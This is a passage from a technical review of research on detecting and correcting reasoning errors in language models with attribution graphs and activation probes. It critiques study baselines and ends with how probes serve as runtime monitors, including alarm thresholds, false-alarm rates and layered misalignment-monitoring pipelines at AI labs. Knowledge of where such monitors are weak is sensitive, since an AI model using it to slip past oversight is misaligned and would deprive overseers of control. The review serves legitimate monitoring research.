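The shape of the graph contributes little to detecting wrong steps in arithmetic. Leaving out the statistics on shape lowered the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909. Leaving out the statistics on the activation and influence of individual nodes instead lowered it to 0.883 and raised the false-positive rate from 37 to 49 percent. In a two-dimensional plot of all the statistics, wrong steps formed a dense cluster inside the region of correct steps, while other parts of that region contained only correct steps.

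A poster by Zhao and colleagues shows five statistics that differ between right and wrong steps in word problems. The total number of active features differs the most, with the averages for right and wrong steps 0.855 standard deviations apart.

This statistic may mostly measure text length. Each token can activate at most 128 features in each of 32 layers, or 4,096 in total. The poster's range of 0.5 to 2 million active features would then correspond to texts of about 120 to 490 tokens. If the two groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, an effect size of 0.855 implies an AUROC of about 0.73, slightly higher than the full method's on these problems. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that wrong solutions tend to be longer. None of the baselines used length, so nobody knows how much of the word-problem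 result length explains.

The researchers also built graphs at the last token before each step, when the model had not yet written any of it. On word problems, these graphs predicted errors as well as graphs of the finished step did (0.703 against 0.702). This is another reason to think the classifier may recognise situations in which Llama is likely to make a mistake, rather than the mistake itself. On arithmetic, the earlier graphs scored 0.860, lower than graphs of the finished step, so finishing the step did add information.

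Length is also a less likely explanation for the arithmetic result. The method still performed best when the researchers compared only expressions with the same number of operators, which keeps problem length roughly constant, but the step's position within the solution still varies.

Graphs of right and wrong outputs also differ in at least one other task, answering questions using retrieved documents. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers per dataset from a model doing this task. Graphs of the right answers were deeper, denser and less dependent on a few central nodes.

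### Transfer between tasks

A classifier trained on one task mostly failed on the others. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| Word problems | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

The classifier beat the best baseline on a new task only when it was trained on arithmetic and tested on Boolean steps. Two of the scores are below 0.5, so the classifier tended to rate correct steps as more suspicious than incorrect ones. For arithmetic and word problems, training on all three tasks together worked nearly as well as training on each task separately, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error if it has examples of each.

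Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns in the computation. A simpler possible explanation is that the fixed cut-offs decision trees learn don't suit every task. For example, a cut-off for the number of active features that works for short expressions could be useless for longer word problems, even if errors changed the graph in the same way. Rescaling the statistics within each task before testing would help distinguish the two.

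Sun and colleagues' detectors transferred from plain sums to word problems, but both tasks required addition. The tasks here require different operations.

### Correcting a step

The researchers also used the graphs to repair two wrong steps. In one case, the model had to evaluate (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)). It correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 to get 98 and added 7 to get 105. It should have added 7 to 14 first and then multiplied 21 by 7, which gives 147.

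The classifier flagged the multiplication step, based on statistics that indicated an unusually high activation in a late layer. The researchers traced this activation in the graph to one feature in the last layer, number 91814, which is associated with multiplication. They returned to the point just before the wrong step, set this feature to zero and let the model continue. This time it wrote 14 + 7 = 21, then 7 × 21 = 147.

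The other repair strengthened a multiplication feature. For (−(5 + (4 × 9))), the model correctly reached 41 but then computed −1 − 41 = −42. When the researchers amplified the feature just before that step, the model wrote −1 × 41 = −41 instead.

These examples show that individual features can change which operation the model uses. They are weaker evidence that the patterns the classifier found cause errors. A feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the next word, so suppressing a multiplication feature there should make the model less likely to write "multiply" whether or not multiplying is a mistake. Zhao and colleagues also chose the features by interpreting them when they already knew the correct step. Applying the same edit to many right and wrong steps would show how often it helps and how often it does damage. They call the repair a proof of concept.

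### Lines of code

He et al. built graphs for individual lines of code written by Gemma 2 2B. Their classifier reached an AUROC of 0.799 for Python, 0.681 for Java and 0.722 for C++, compared with at most 0.591 for any baseline. It transferred poorly between languages, with AUROCs from 0.532 to 0.622.

The code results are poor evidence that the graph method detects errors, partly because the labels make the scores hard to interpret. GPT-4o labeled the lines and was told to mark a line that violated the task, and every line after it, as wrong. Later lines are therefore more likely to be labeled wrong, even when they contain no new error, so a classifier could do well partly by estimating how far into the program a line is. That would fit the rise in AUROC from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as programs got longer. The baselines include neither a line number nor a trained probe. The study also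 reports that suppressing one feature corrected a faulty binary search, changing "high = mid" to "high = mid - 1", but this single success has the same weaknesses as the arithmetic repairs.

### Why plain probes failed here

The most puzzling result in Zhao and colleagues' study is how badly the two plain probes did. A logistic regression and a small MLP scored at most 0.56 on any task, although simple probes have detected errors well in other studies. In one of them, *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) used the same Llama model. They wrote 500 mathematics problems with two to four parts and inserted ready-made answers to the earlier parts, some of them wrong. A linear probe almost perfectly distinguished contexts that contained a wrong answer from those that didn't.

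| | Zhao and colleagues, arithmetic | Sun and colleagues, sums | Goel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Source of the error | The model | The model | The researchers |
| Activations used | Average over the step | Equals sign, before the answer | Average over the prompt |
| Share of wrong cases | 1.2% | About half | About two thirds |
| Result | AUROC 0.54 | Over 90% accuracy | AUROC 0.997 |

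Averaging can't be the whole explanation, since Goel and colleagues also averaged. But it may have weakened Zhao and colleagues' probes, because an average over tokens contains little information about how many tokens there were. The graph statistics include the total number of active features, so if length helps predict errors, the graph method had information that the probes mostly lacked.

Token position could matter more. Sun and colleagues probed the equals sign, a position for which Zhao and colleagues report no results. Zhao and colleagues tried the last token of the step, which did slightly worse than the average, but by then the model has written the result and is predicting the next token. But in Zhao and colleagues' two repaired examples, the arithmetic was correct and the model had chosen the wrong operation, so the equals sign may also be too late for such errors. A probe just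 before the model names the operation would be a better test.

Class imbalance seems a weak explanation for the arithmetic result. A probe can learn poorly from too few errors, but the arithmetic training set contained about 1,500 wrong steps, more than twice the total number of sums that Sun and colleagues used for training. With the same imbalance, a logistic regression on the graph statistics reached 0.895. The regression had only a few dozen inputs, compared with 4,096 for the probe, so overfitting may partly explain the probe's result. Imbalance could also have led the researchers to choose the wrong layer for the probe. They selected it on a small validation set, which may have contained very few errors, and for Boolean steps and word problems they chose the embedding layer, which comes before any computation.

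Noisy labels don't explain the gap either, because the graph classifier used the same ones. The meaning of the labels could matter more, since Goel and colleagues' probe detected a wrong answer that was already in the text. With last-token activations, most of the signal appeared after a single layer, which suggests that the model needs little computation to register such an error. Among the problems with an inserted error, the same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. So its near-perfect score doesn't imply that it would detect Llama's own mistakes.

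Transcoder features may also make some information easier to extract. Subhnil and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish problems that a model could not solve from problems where a solution went wrong partway through. The classifier did better with transcoder activations than with ordinary ones. They suspect this is partly because the transcoders supply 40 to 64 times as many numbers, but they did not test a random encoding of the same width.

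None of these explanations fully accounts for an AUROC of 0.54. The best arithmetic baseline, a score called energy, combines the logits at the last token into one number and reaches 0.765 without any training. Those logits are computed from the activations, so the activations must contain at least that much information about errors. The expressions also vary in difficulty, so even a probe that detected only their length should have beaten chance. The activations evidently contained a usable signal that these probes failed to detect. *ReProbe* (2025) supports this view, since it reports that a small transformer can reliably evaluate reasoning steps from a model's internal states.

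The advantage of graphs over probes is therefore smaller than the gap between 0.925 and 0.544. A fairer comparison would use probes at several positions within each step, train them on equal numbers of right and wrong steps, and give both methods the length of the text. Zhao and colleagues have released their labelled steps and transcoders, so other researchers could run this comparison.

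## Errors in chains of reasoning

A detector that checks single steps, like the graph method of Zhao and colleagues, does not show whether a whole solution will fail, because a model can correct an error a few lines later or make one after a page of correct work. Three studies from 2026 applied probes to whole solutions. Goel and colleagues tested whether a probe detects a wrong value they had inserted into the chain. Yuan and colleagues predicted whether a model's own solution would end in a wrong answer. Subhnil and colleagues looked for the step at which a solution failed.

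### A planted wrong value

Goel and colleagues inserted five kinds of wrong answer for earlier parts of their problems, such as answers that were one too high, ten times too large, or the result of adding instead of multiplying. Their linear probe distinguished these corrupted prompts from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.985 to 0.997, depending on the model. When they trained the probe on four kinds of error and tested it on the fifth, the AUROC stayed above 0.91 in every model.

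Because the planted error is visible in the text, the probe only has to detect that a number in the prompt doesn't fit the others, not that something has broken down inside the model. A program that redid the arithmetic could do the same. Some of the errors can be detected without even checking the arithmetic. When the researchers averaged the activations over the whole prompt in Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached about 0.91 at layer 0, before the model had done any computation. An average at that depth contains little more than which words and digits occur in the prompt, so corrupted prompts must often contain unusual ones. The rise from 0.91 to 0.99 does depend on the model's processing.

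Goel and colleagues also ran each problem with and without the planted value to test whether the same probe's score identified the cases where the value turned a right final answer into a wrong one. The score did no better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. They had predicted that a score that stayed high through several parts of a problem would be a better sign than a single high score, but neither predicted which answers would change.

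This result is less conclusive than it looks. The models solved only 23 to 31 percent of the clean problems, so the planted value could make few right answers wrong, and it lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points. The researchers put solutions that were wrong with or without the planted value in the same class as solutions that stayed right. They trained the probe to detect planted values, so a probe trained on the final answers might do better.

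The models' written output gave no useful warning of errors. None of the four instruction-tuned models expressed any doubt in its 258 solutions. When required to rate their confidence, the models gave ratings mostly at the two ends of the scale, and answers with the lowest ratings were wrong about as often as answers with the highest.

Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-4B left the probe's score almost unchanged but cut accuracy on corrupted problems from 27.9 to 1.2 percent. Goel and colleagues conclude that reasoning widens the gap between what the model represents and what it outputs. But the responses averaged about 90 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model, so a length limit may have cut many of them off.

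The researchers also tried three ways of responding to an alarm. The table shows the results for 65 corrupted problems with Qwen2.5-3B.

| Response to an alarm | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model again | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the suspect value | 21 | 16 |
| Sample several continuations and pick one | 4 | 1 |

Sampling also rescued four answers and broke none with Llama-3.1-8B, but it took roughly ten times as much computation. Replacing the value worked well when the planted error was a wrong unit (seven rescued, one broken) and badly when it was a percentage of the wrong quantity (two rescued, four broken). After the replacement, the probe raised an alarm in 32 to 39 percent of cases, down from nearly all, but accuracy barely improved, which is expected if the models would have failed most of these problems anyway.

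### Predicting a wrong final answer

Yuan and colleagues studied errors that the models made themselves. They trained a probe for each of nine models on 100 mathematics problems and tested five of the probes on 200 new problems. Their headline AUROC of 0.95 is for one model, Qwen2.5-3B.

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, cross-validated on the 100 | AUROC on 200 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
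| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.936 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.762 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.956 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.977 | – |

The scores for the two largest models come only from cross-validation, which the researchers also used to choose the best layer. These scores could be much lower on new problems, as the 1.5B model's score was.

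It is also suspicious that Qwen2.5-72B solved fewer problems than the 1.5B model. Solutions were limited to 512 tokens in some experiments and 1,024 in others. A solution that hits the limit has no final answer and would count as wrong. The probe reads the last token, where it could easily distinguish a finished solution from one cut off mid-calculation. If larger models write longer solutions, some of the high scores may come from detecting cut-off solutions rather than faulty reasoning.

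Testing at the end of the first step avoids the problem, because no solution has reached the limit by then. On 89 solutions by Qwen2.5-3B, the AUROC at that point was 0.787, with a 95 percent interval from 0.634 to 0.840. Testing at the end of the full solution gave only 0.800 on the same 89. Yuan and colleagues write that the first step captures 98 percent of full performance, but that percentage is relative to the 0.800, not the earlier 0.95. Difficulty could still explain much of the early signal, since a hard problem is hard from the first step and tends to need a long solution.

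A classifier trained on the text of the first step was meant to show that the signal is hidden from readers, and it reached an AUROC of only 0.590. But this classifier used only word frequencies and had no access to the problem, while the activations at the end of the first step also carry information about the problem. The gap of about 0.20 may therefore measure how well the problem's difficulty can be predicted from the problem itself.

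In one example, the model was asked how much milk 52 cows give in a week at 5 litres a day each. It wrote 52 × 5 = 260 and then 260 × 30 = 7,800, using 30 days for a week. The probe gave this solution an error score of 0.932, while the model rated its confidence at 5 out of 5. The model's rating is misleading, but the error isn't hidden, because anyone who reads the second line can see it.

Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem, which rules out difficulty as an explanation, gives a much lower estimate of the signal. The difference in error scores was 0.55 standard deviations for Qwen2.5-3B, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores are normally distributed with equal spread. The same calculation gives 0.67 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.69 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.54 for Qwen2.5-14B. These estimates are based on 13 to 24 problems per model. In the DeepSeek model, wrong attempts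 had slightly lower error scores than right ones, though with only 14 problems the difference could be chance. The 0.95 therefore seems to come mostly from telling problems apart rather than from telling right attempts from wrong ones.

The probes are also specific to the subject they were trained on. Probes trained on mathematics had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55 on science questions. Probes trained on science questions reached 0.54 and 0.69 on new ones.

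### Diagnostic, not causal

After four attempts to correct errors with the signal, Yuan and colleagues conclude that it is "diagnostic, not causal". They compare it to a thermometer, which measures a fever but cannot cure it. On this view, the activations summarise how well the solution is going, but later computation doesn't depend on that summary, so changing it wouldn't correct the errors.

Only some of the four attempts test that claim. One asked two models to revise their solutions. Revising every solution lowered accuracy by three percentage points in both models, while revising only the solutions that the researchers knew to be wrong raised it by one. Even a perfect detector would therefore have barely improved accuracy, because the models rarely repaired a solution when asked, just as Gemma rarely repaired a flagged sum. This result reflects the models' limited ability to revise,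 so it isn't evidence about what the signal does inside them.

Another attempt used the probe to choose among several solutions. Qwen2.5-3B wrote twelve solutions per problem, and at least one was right for 88 percent of the problems. The probe's choice was right for 62 percent, compared with 56 percent for a random choice and 75 percent for a majority vote. One would expect this from an AUROC of about 0.65 on attempts at the same problem. A signal can be too weak to choose well among solutions whether or not it is causal.

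Replacing the activations of a failing run with those from a correct solution lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 65 to 35 percent and left Qwen2.5-7B at 33 percent. Subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy to 47 percent, which seems to contradict the conclusion. However, the gain may be only two problems out of 15, since every percentage reported for that model in this experiment is a multiple of one fifteenth.

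Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, tested the same claim much more thoroughly. They trained a model with three million parameters to solve a puzzle by combining six given numbers to reach a target. The model can write a special word to undo a move and return to an earlier position. Because the model is so small, they could try edits at many layers, attention heads and points in the solution.

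A linear probe predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC that was well above chance early in the solution and rose to about 0.94 at the end. The researchers then steered the model along directions obtained in three ways, one of which directly maximised the probability of a correct answer. Steering changed the length of solutions and how often the model backtracked, but it barely improved accuracy. When the researchers varied the number of attention heads they steered, the best settings corrected 5 of 256 puzzles and spoiled 3 or 4 others. The experiment tested only edits that add a fixed direction, in a tiny model that does a single task.

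Other edits to reasoning activations can produce right answers. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on arithmetic problems. The researchers copied the activations of one token in a written solution into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. The second run often gave the right answer, sometimes even when the written solution had ended in a wrong one. In a follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), an average of 17 percent of the copied states worked in Llama and 28 percent in Qwen.

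These results are compatible with the failure of steering. The copied states carry information about one problem's answer, whereas an error direction is an average over many problems. The direction may indicate that something is wrong, but not whether the answer should be 12 or 1,820. To use the copied states, a monitor would need a way to select which ones to copy, because most of them fail.

Errors can be very easy to correct when the model only has to choose between two answers. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them invalid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time, but a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Much of this information was already in the model's output. The logit for YES generally exceeded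 the logit for NO by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid, and that margin alone gave an AUROC of 0.887.

The researchers therefore changed the rule to accept YES only when its logit was higher by a fixed amount, which they estimated on other problems. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. This fix can't be applied to a long solution, because it requires a judgment in the form of a single number that can be compared with a threshold.

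### Three kinds of failed solution

A wrong final answer can mean that the problem was beyond the model, that the model was unlucky, or that one bad step ruined a promising attempt. Subhnil and colleagues separate these cases by restarting the model from many points along each wrong solution. Let *V*ₜ be the share of restarts after step *t* that reach the right answer. The best chance still ahead is

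*V*\*ₜ = max(*V*ₜ, *V*ₜ₊₁, …, *V*_T),

where *T* is the last step. A solution counts as recoverable at step *t* if *V*\*ₜ is above 0.1. Suppose the researchers restart three wrong solutions eight times from each of six points, and count the successes:

| Restart after step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem beyond the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near miss | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
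| Lost at one step | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The first problem is beyond the model's reach from the start. The near miss stays recoverable to the end, since one success in eight gives a value of 0.125, and another attempt would have a fair chance. The last solution fails at step 8, where the model might, for instance, have made a sign error. The zero after step 4 does not count as the point of failure, because three restarts from a later point succeeded, so *V*\* is 0.375 after step 4 and falls to zero only after step 8.

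Each case calls for a different response. A near miss needs another attempt, a lost solution needs a restart from before the bad step, and a problem beyond the model needs a stronger model or a person. Here, "beyond the model" means only that almost no restart succeeded within the length limit.

The researchers ran Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. Of the 8B model's wrong solutions, about 53 percent were to problems beyond its ability, 38 percent went wrong at one step, and 9 percent were near misses. Their correctness probe estimated the probability that each finished solution was right, and they counted the probe as having missed a wrong solution if its estimate was at least one half.

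| Kind of wrong solution | Missed, Qwen3-4B | Missed, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem beyond the model | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Lost at one step | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 49.0% | 46.6% |

These rates depend on the cutoff. Only about 17 percent of the 8B model's solutions were wrong, so a well-calibrated probe will rarely put the chance of success below one half. A higher cutoff would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

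Even after controlling for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the initial chance of success, the probe was 12.5 percentage points more likely to miss a lost solution than a near miss with the 8B model, and 3.7 points more likely with the 4B model. One possible reason is that a sound derivation from a wrong sign resembles a correct solution, whereas a near miss may show hesitation to the end. If so, the probe would be least useful in the cases where restarting from the right point would help most.

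However, this weakness depends partly on how the probe is built and trained. Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same activations, using the success rates of the restarts as labels for wrong solutions. With the 8B model, the original probe gave a random lost solution a better score than a random near miss 76 percent of the time, while the second did so 40 percent of the time. The probes also differed in design and training schedule, so the new labels may not be the only cause of this difference. The second probe was slightly worse at separating right solutions from wrong ones, with an AUROC about 0.025 lower.

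### Finding the step

Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to read a whole finished solution and pick the step that made it fail. They counted a guess as correct if it was within two steps of the right one, where each step is at least 400 tokens long. They compared the probe with the fixed-fraction rule, which uses only the solution's length.

At 4B, the probe was correct for 46.3 percent of 2,289 lost solutions and the rule for 46.9 percent. The probe didn't beat the rule in any of ten training runs. At 8B, a different probe, trained on the restart rates, scored 42.9 percent against the rule's 50.3 percent. The rule does well because these steps tend to come late, typically 70 to 75 percent of the way through. An average of five 4B probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one version of the training and by a smaller, uncertain amount in the other. So the activations may contain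 some information about the step, but these probes extract very little of it.

The correctness probe's estimate of success barely drops at the step where the model loses the solution. In the 8B model, the estimate was only half a percentage point lower at that step than at other steps about as far along. In the 4B model, the researchers found no difference.

This suggests why a probe can predict failure without locating it. Much of what predicts a wrong answer, such as the problem's difficulty, is the same before and after the bad step. A probe that relies on such properties will give a high probability of failure throughout a hard problem, and its output will not change at the point of failure. In the opposite case, Goel and colleagues planted wrong values at definite places in the text, but detecting them did not predict the outcome. None of the three studies shows a single probe that detects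 an error, predicts its effect and finds where it happened.

Technical problems may have hidden a stronger signal. An indexing mistake meant that the stored activations came from slightly too early in each step, and for about half of the solutions, the activations recorded for the final step came from an earlier step. The labels are also noisy. The researchers labelled 815 lost solutions twice, using separate sets of restarts, and the two labels gave different kinds of failure for 84 of them. Nobody knows how well a perfect method would score against these labels.

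Restarting the model from different points in a solution is a more direct way to find the step with the error. A search that checked about 6.6 points per solution came within two steps of the labelled step 80.4 percent of the time. But the search reused the restart results that had defined the labels, so this figure overstates how well it would work with fresh restarts.

A puzzle with computable answers could supply cleaner labels. Nwadike and colleagues label every position in their number puzzle by whether the target can still be reached, which a program can determine by exhaustive search. These labels still need checking, because the paper describes the numbers 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 as a dead end for the target 425, but 450 − (3 × 50 ÷ 10 + 10) is 425.

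### What activations add to the text

A probe looks more or less impressive depending on what researchers compare it with. The table compares the scores of several probes with those of methods that use no internal activations.

| Task and model | Method without activations | Its AUROC | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step, Qwen2.5-3B (Yuan and colleagues) | Word frequencies | 0.59 | 0.79 |
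| Full solution, Qwen2.5-3B (Yuan and colleagues) | Stated confidence | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Full solution, Qwen2.5-3B (Yuan and colleagues) | Agreement among five solutions | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Full solution, Qwen3-8B (Subhnil and colleagues) | Eleven text features, linear classifier | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Full solution, Qwen3-8B (Subhnil and colleagues) | Same features, decision trees | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Written conclusion, 4B model (Villuri and colleagues) | Ten text features | 0.95 | 0.82 |
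| Yes-or-no verdict, Qwen3-0.6B (Villuri and colleagues) | Difference between two logits | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Yes-or-no verdict, Qwen3-8B (Villuri and colleagues) | Difference between two logits | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The eleven features that Subhnil and colleagues used include the position of the final answer, the length of sentences, and how often the model checks its work or backtracks. They decided before the experiment that a probe must beat the best method based on such features by 0.05 to count as using information from the activations. The probe beat the decision trees by only about 0.035 at both model sizes, so it failed this test. It would have passed at both sizes if the linear classifier had been the baseline. The conclusion therefore depends on how carefully the researchers built the baseline.

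Adding the probe's score to the eleven features raised the AUROC by about 0.04. This gain is small and falls short of 0.05, but it is statistically clear, so the activations do add something.

Text did even better in the experiment by Villuri and colleagues in which models had to write a logical conclusion themselves. Ten simple features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, beat the probe by about 0.13, because these models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognise. Cut-off solutions could have given the probes of Yuan and colleagues the same kind of cue. A text classifier with access to the full solution would show how much of the 0.95 depends on that cue.

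The way researchers label answers as correct can also create a false signal. Villuri and colleagues first marked a conclusion as correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference. With those labels, the probe scored 0.856 and the text features 0.870. Two strong language models then judged the same kind of answers, and the share marked correct under a strict standard fell from 15.7 to 5.5 percent. The keyword labels partly recorded which words an answer contained, which a probe can predict from any activations that reflect the wording.

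A stricter test compares a model's activations with another model's instead of with the text. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations from either that model or a different one as it read the question. If a model has private knowledge of whether it will answer correctly, its own activations should predict this better than another model's. For mathematics, probes on another model of similar size did about as well, even on problems that one model solved and the other failed. For factual questions on which the two models differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 percent.

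The likely explanation is that probes on mathematics questions mostly detect how hard a problem is, which can be detected from any capable model's activations. Factual questions are different because each model has memorized different facts. But these probes use only activations from the question, so the experiment does not test whether a model's activations while it works on a solution contain private information about a mistake it has just made.

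Kirin's early-warning probe for logic puzzles did much better than the probabilities of the model's own tokens. He then compared it with a stronger baseline, which included the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. This baseline had an AUROC of 0.709, and adding activations from the first stretch of reasoning raised it to 0.758. The 95 percent interval for the gain runs from 0.008 to 0.089, so the early reasoning seems to add information that was not in the activations when the model had only read the problem.

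## Monitoring a running model

Researchers usually test an error detector on stored activations, after the model has finished its answer. A monitor has to produce its score while the model is still writing, early enough to prevent a wrong result from causing harm. Its operators also have to decide in advance what score should trigger an alarm and how to respond to one.

### From activations to an alarm

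A monitor for addition could use Sun and colleagues' probe, which predicts the correct first digit of the answer. The monitor would scan the model's output for an equals sign, copy the residual-stream vector at that token from one chosen layer, and run the probe on it. If the model then wrote a different first digit from the one the probe predicted, the monitor would raise an alarm before the model finished the number.

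Most reasoning steps contain no single number to compare, so for those the program would copy the vector at the end of each step and pass it to an error probe, which returns a score between 0 and 1. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar setup for Google's Gemini models, although those probes are meant to detect misuse rather than mistakes. They take the activations of every token from one middle layer during a single forward pass.

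To set the threshold, the developer needs scores from runs known to be fine. The simplest choice is the highest score among *m* such runs. The chance that its false-positive rate exceeds *f* is (1 − *f*)*ᵐ*. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, had 69 such runs in one of its four settings, enough for 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than 4.25 percent. Another setting had only 23 suitable runs, too few for even a 10 percent limit, so that setting got no threshold. At the same confidence, a limit of 1 percent requires at least 299 runs, and 0.1 percent requires 2,995.

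The calculation assumes that later runs resemble those used to set the threshold. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the study's threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10 percent gave them in 18.67 percent of test cases. The threshold for a 5 percent limit gave none, so many harmless runs must have scored between the two thresholds.

After an alarm, the monitor can stop the model, have it redo the step, give the step to a program or refer the step to a person. Redoing the step helps little if the model repeats its mistake, as Gemma usually did with flagged sums. Skipping doubtful steps can sharply reduce accuracy. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) describes a pilot system that tracked a state through a long series of events. When it skipped the events it had read with low confidence, the share of correct final states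 fell from 80.2 percent to between 0.5 and 1.5 percent.

### How many alarms are false

Suppose a model writes 10,000 reasoning steps and 1 percent of them are wrong. The graph method of Zhao and colleagues, set to catch 95 percent of wrong arithmetic steps, also flags 37 percent of right ones. It would raise 95 true alarms and 3,663 false ones, so about one alarm in 40 would be right. In general, if a share π of steps is wrong and the detector catches a share *r* of them, the share of alarms that are right is

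π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

The table applies this to the same 10,000 steps, with 95 percent of errors caught each time.

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 95 | 3,663 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 95 | 990 | 9% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 10 | 91% |

A false-alarm rate of about 1 percent would therefore make about half of the alarms worth acting on. Published detectors have much higher rates. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) tested probes that detect errors when a model calls a software tool. At a threshold that caught 90 percent of the errors, the probes also flagged about 34 percent of correct calls in models with 70 billion parameters, and 50 to 60 percent in models with about eight billion.

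Long solutions require a still lower false-alarm rate. If a solution has 50 steps and false alarms are independent, a monitor with a 1 percent rate per step will interrupt 39 percent of flawless solutions. It would need a rate of about 0.1 percent to interrupt only 5 percent of them.

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on how alarms are handled. If a person needs five minutes to check each one, checking the 3,758 alarms in the first row takes 313 hours and finds 95 errors. If a program can check a step in under a millisecond, false alarms hardly matter, but then the program could also check all 10,000 steps, which would make the monitor unnecessary.

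Having the model redo each flagged step lies between these cases. It would fix about 11 of the 95 errors if the model corrected them at the same rate as Gemma corrected flagged sums. But redoing the 3,663 correct steps would cancel this gain if it made just 0.3 percent of them wrong, and Sun and colleagues' test was far too small to rule that out.

Lee gives an example of such a loss from a different kind of alarm, based on token probabilities. A system recorded what customers wanted in a set of dialogues and withheld any change to the record that looked uncertain. Of the 1,288 changes it withheld, 1,162 would have been correct. The share of turns with a fully correct record fell from 62 to 50 percent.

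A weak detector is more useful as a first filter. If a second check caught 90 percent of the errors passed to it and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the correct steps, about 86 true and 37 false alarms would remain from the original 3,758. The second check would have to examine only 38 percent of all steps, and the filter would have missed five errors. The Gemini study tested a combination of this kind, which accepts the probe's classification when the score is very high or very low and passes the other 8 percent of cases to a language model. The combination made fewer mistakes than either method alone, though the error bars are wide.

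### Cost and transfer

A linear probe adds very little computation to a running model. For a model with eight billion parameters and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, the probe needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, while the model itself needs roughly 16 billion. Copying the activations also adds little time. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, copying one layer from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model added no measurable delay for single requests and a 0.067 percent delay for batches of eight. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* estimates that its probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

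Building a probe costs more, but not much. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports up to two hours of training on one GPU and about $7,000 of computing for the whole project, including the methods it compared with probes. A script can label the training examples for sums, but someone has to decide which reasoning steps are wrong.

The larger burden may be repeating the work whenever the task or the model changes. Detectors trained on plain sums worked on addition in word problems, but Yuan and colleagues' mathematics probes performed close to chance on science questions. Lee found a similar failure when only the format changed. A small classifier trained to read state changes from Qwen3.5-0.8B in two text formats did no better than chance in a third, a spreadsheet.

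A new version of a model also has different activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) explores reusing a probe by describing each example in terms of its relation to a fixed set of anchor examples (300 for mathematics problems) instead of its raw activations. Most of the computing goes into generating responses with the new model and recording its activations. The updated models in the paper's tests had only been fine-tuned on 256 or 512 examples, a far smaller change than a new release.

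A monitor's scores can also depend on the hardware it runs on. Lee's classifier scores each possible reading of an event, and its lead is the gap between the two highest scores. When he ran identical inputs on two machines, the lead changed by as much as 46.9. In one version of the system, 175 of 299 test inputs contained at least one correct reading with a lead below 46.9. A developer should therefore set the threshold on the hardware that will run the monitor.

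### Probes in deployed systems

OpenAI already uses activation probes to monitor its own staff's use of its models. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the probes as "layer 0" of a system with several stages. A language model reviews activity next, followed by an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. This order suits detectors with many false alarms, because checks that take little compute come first and people come last.

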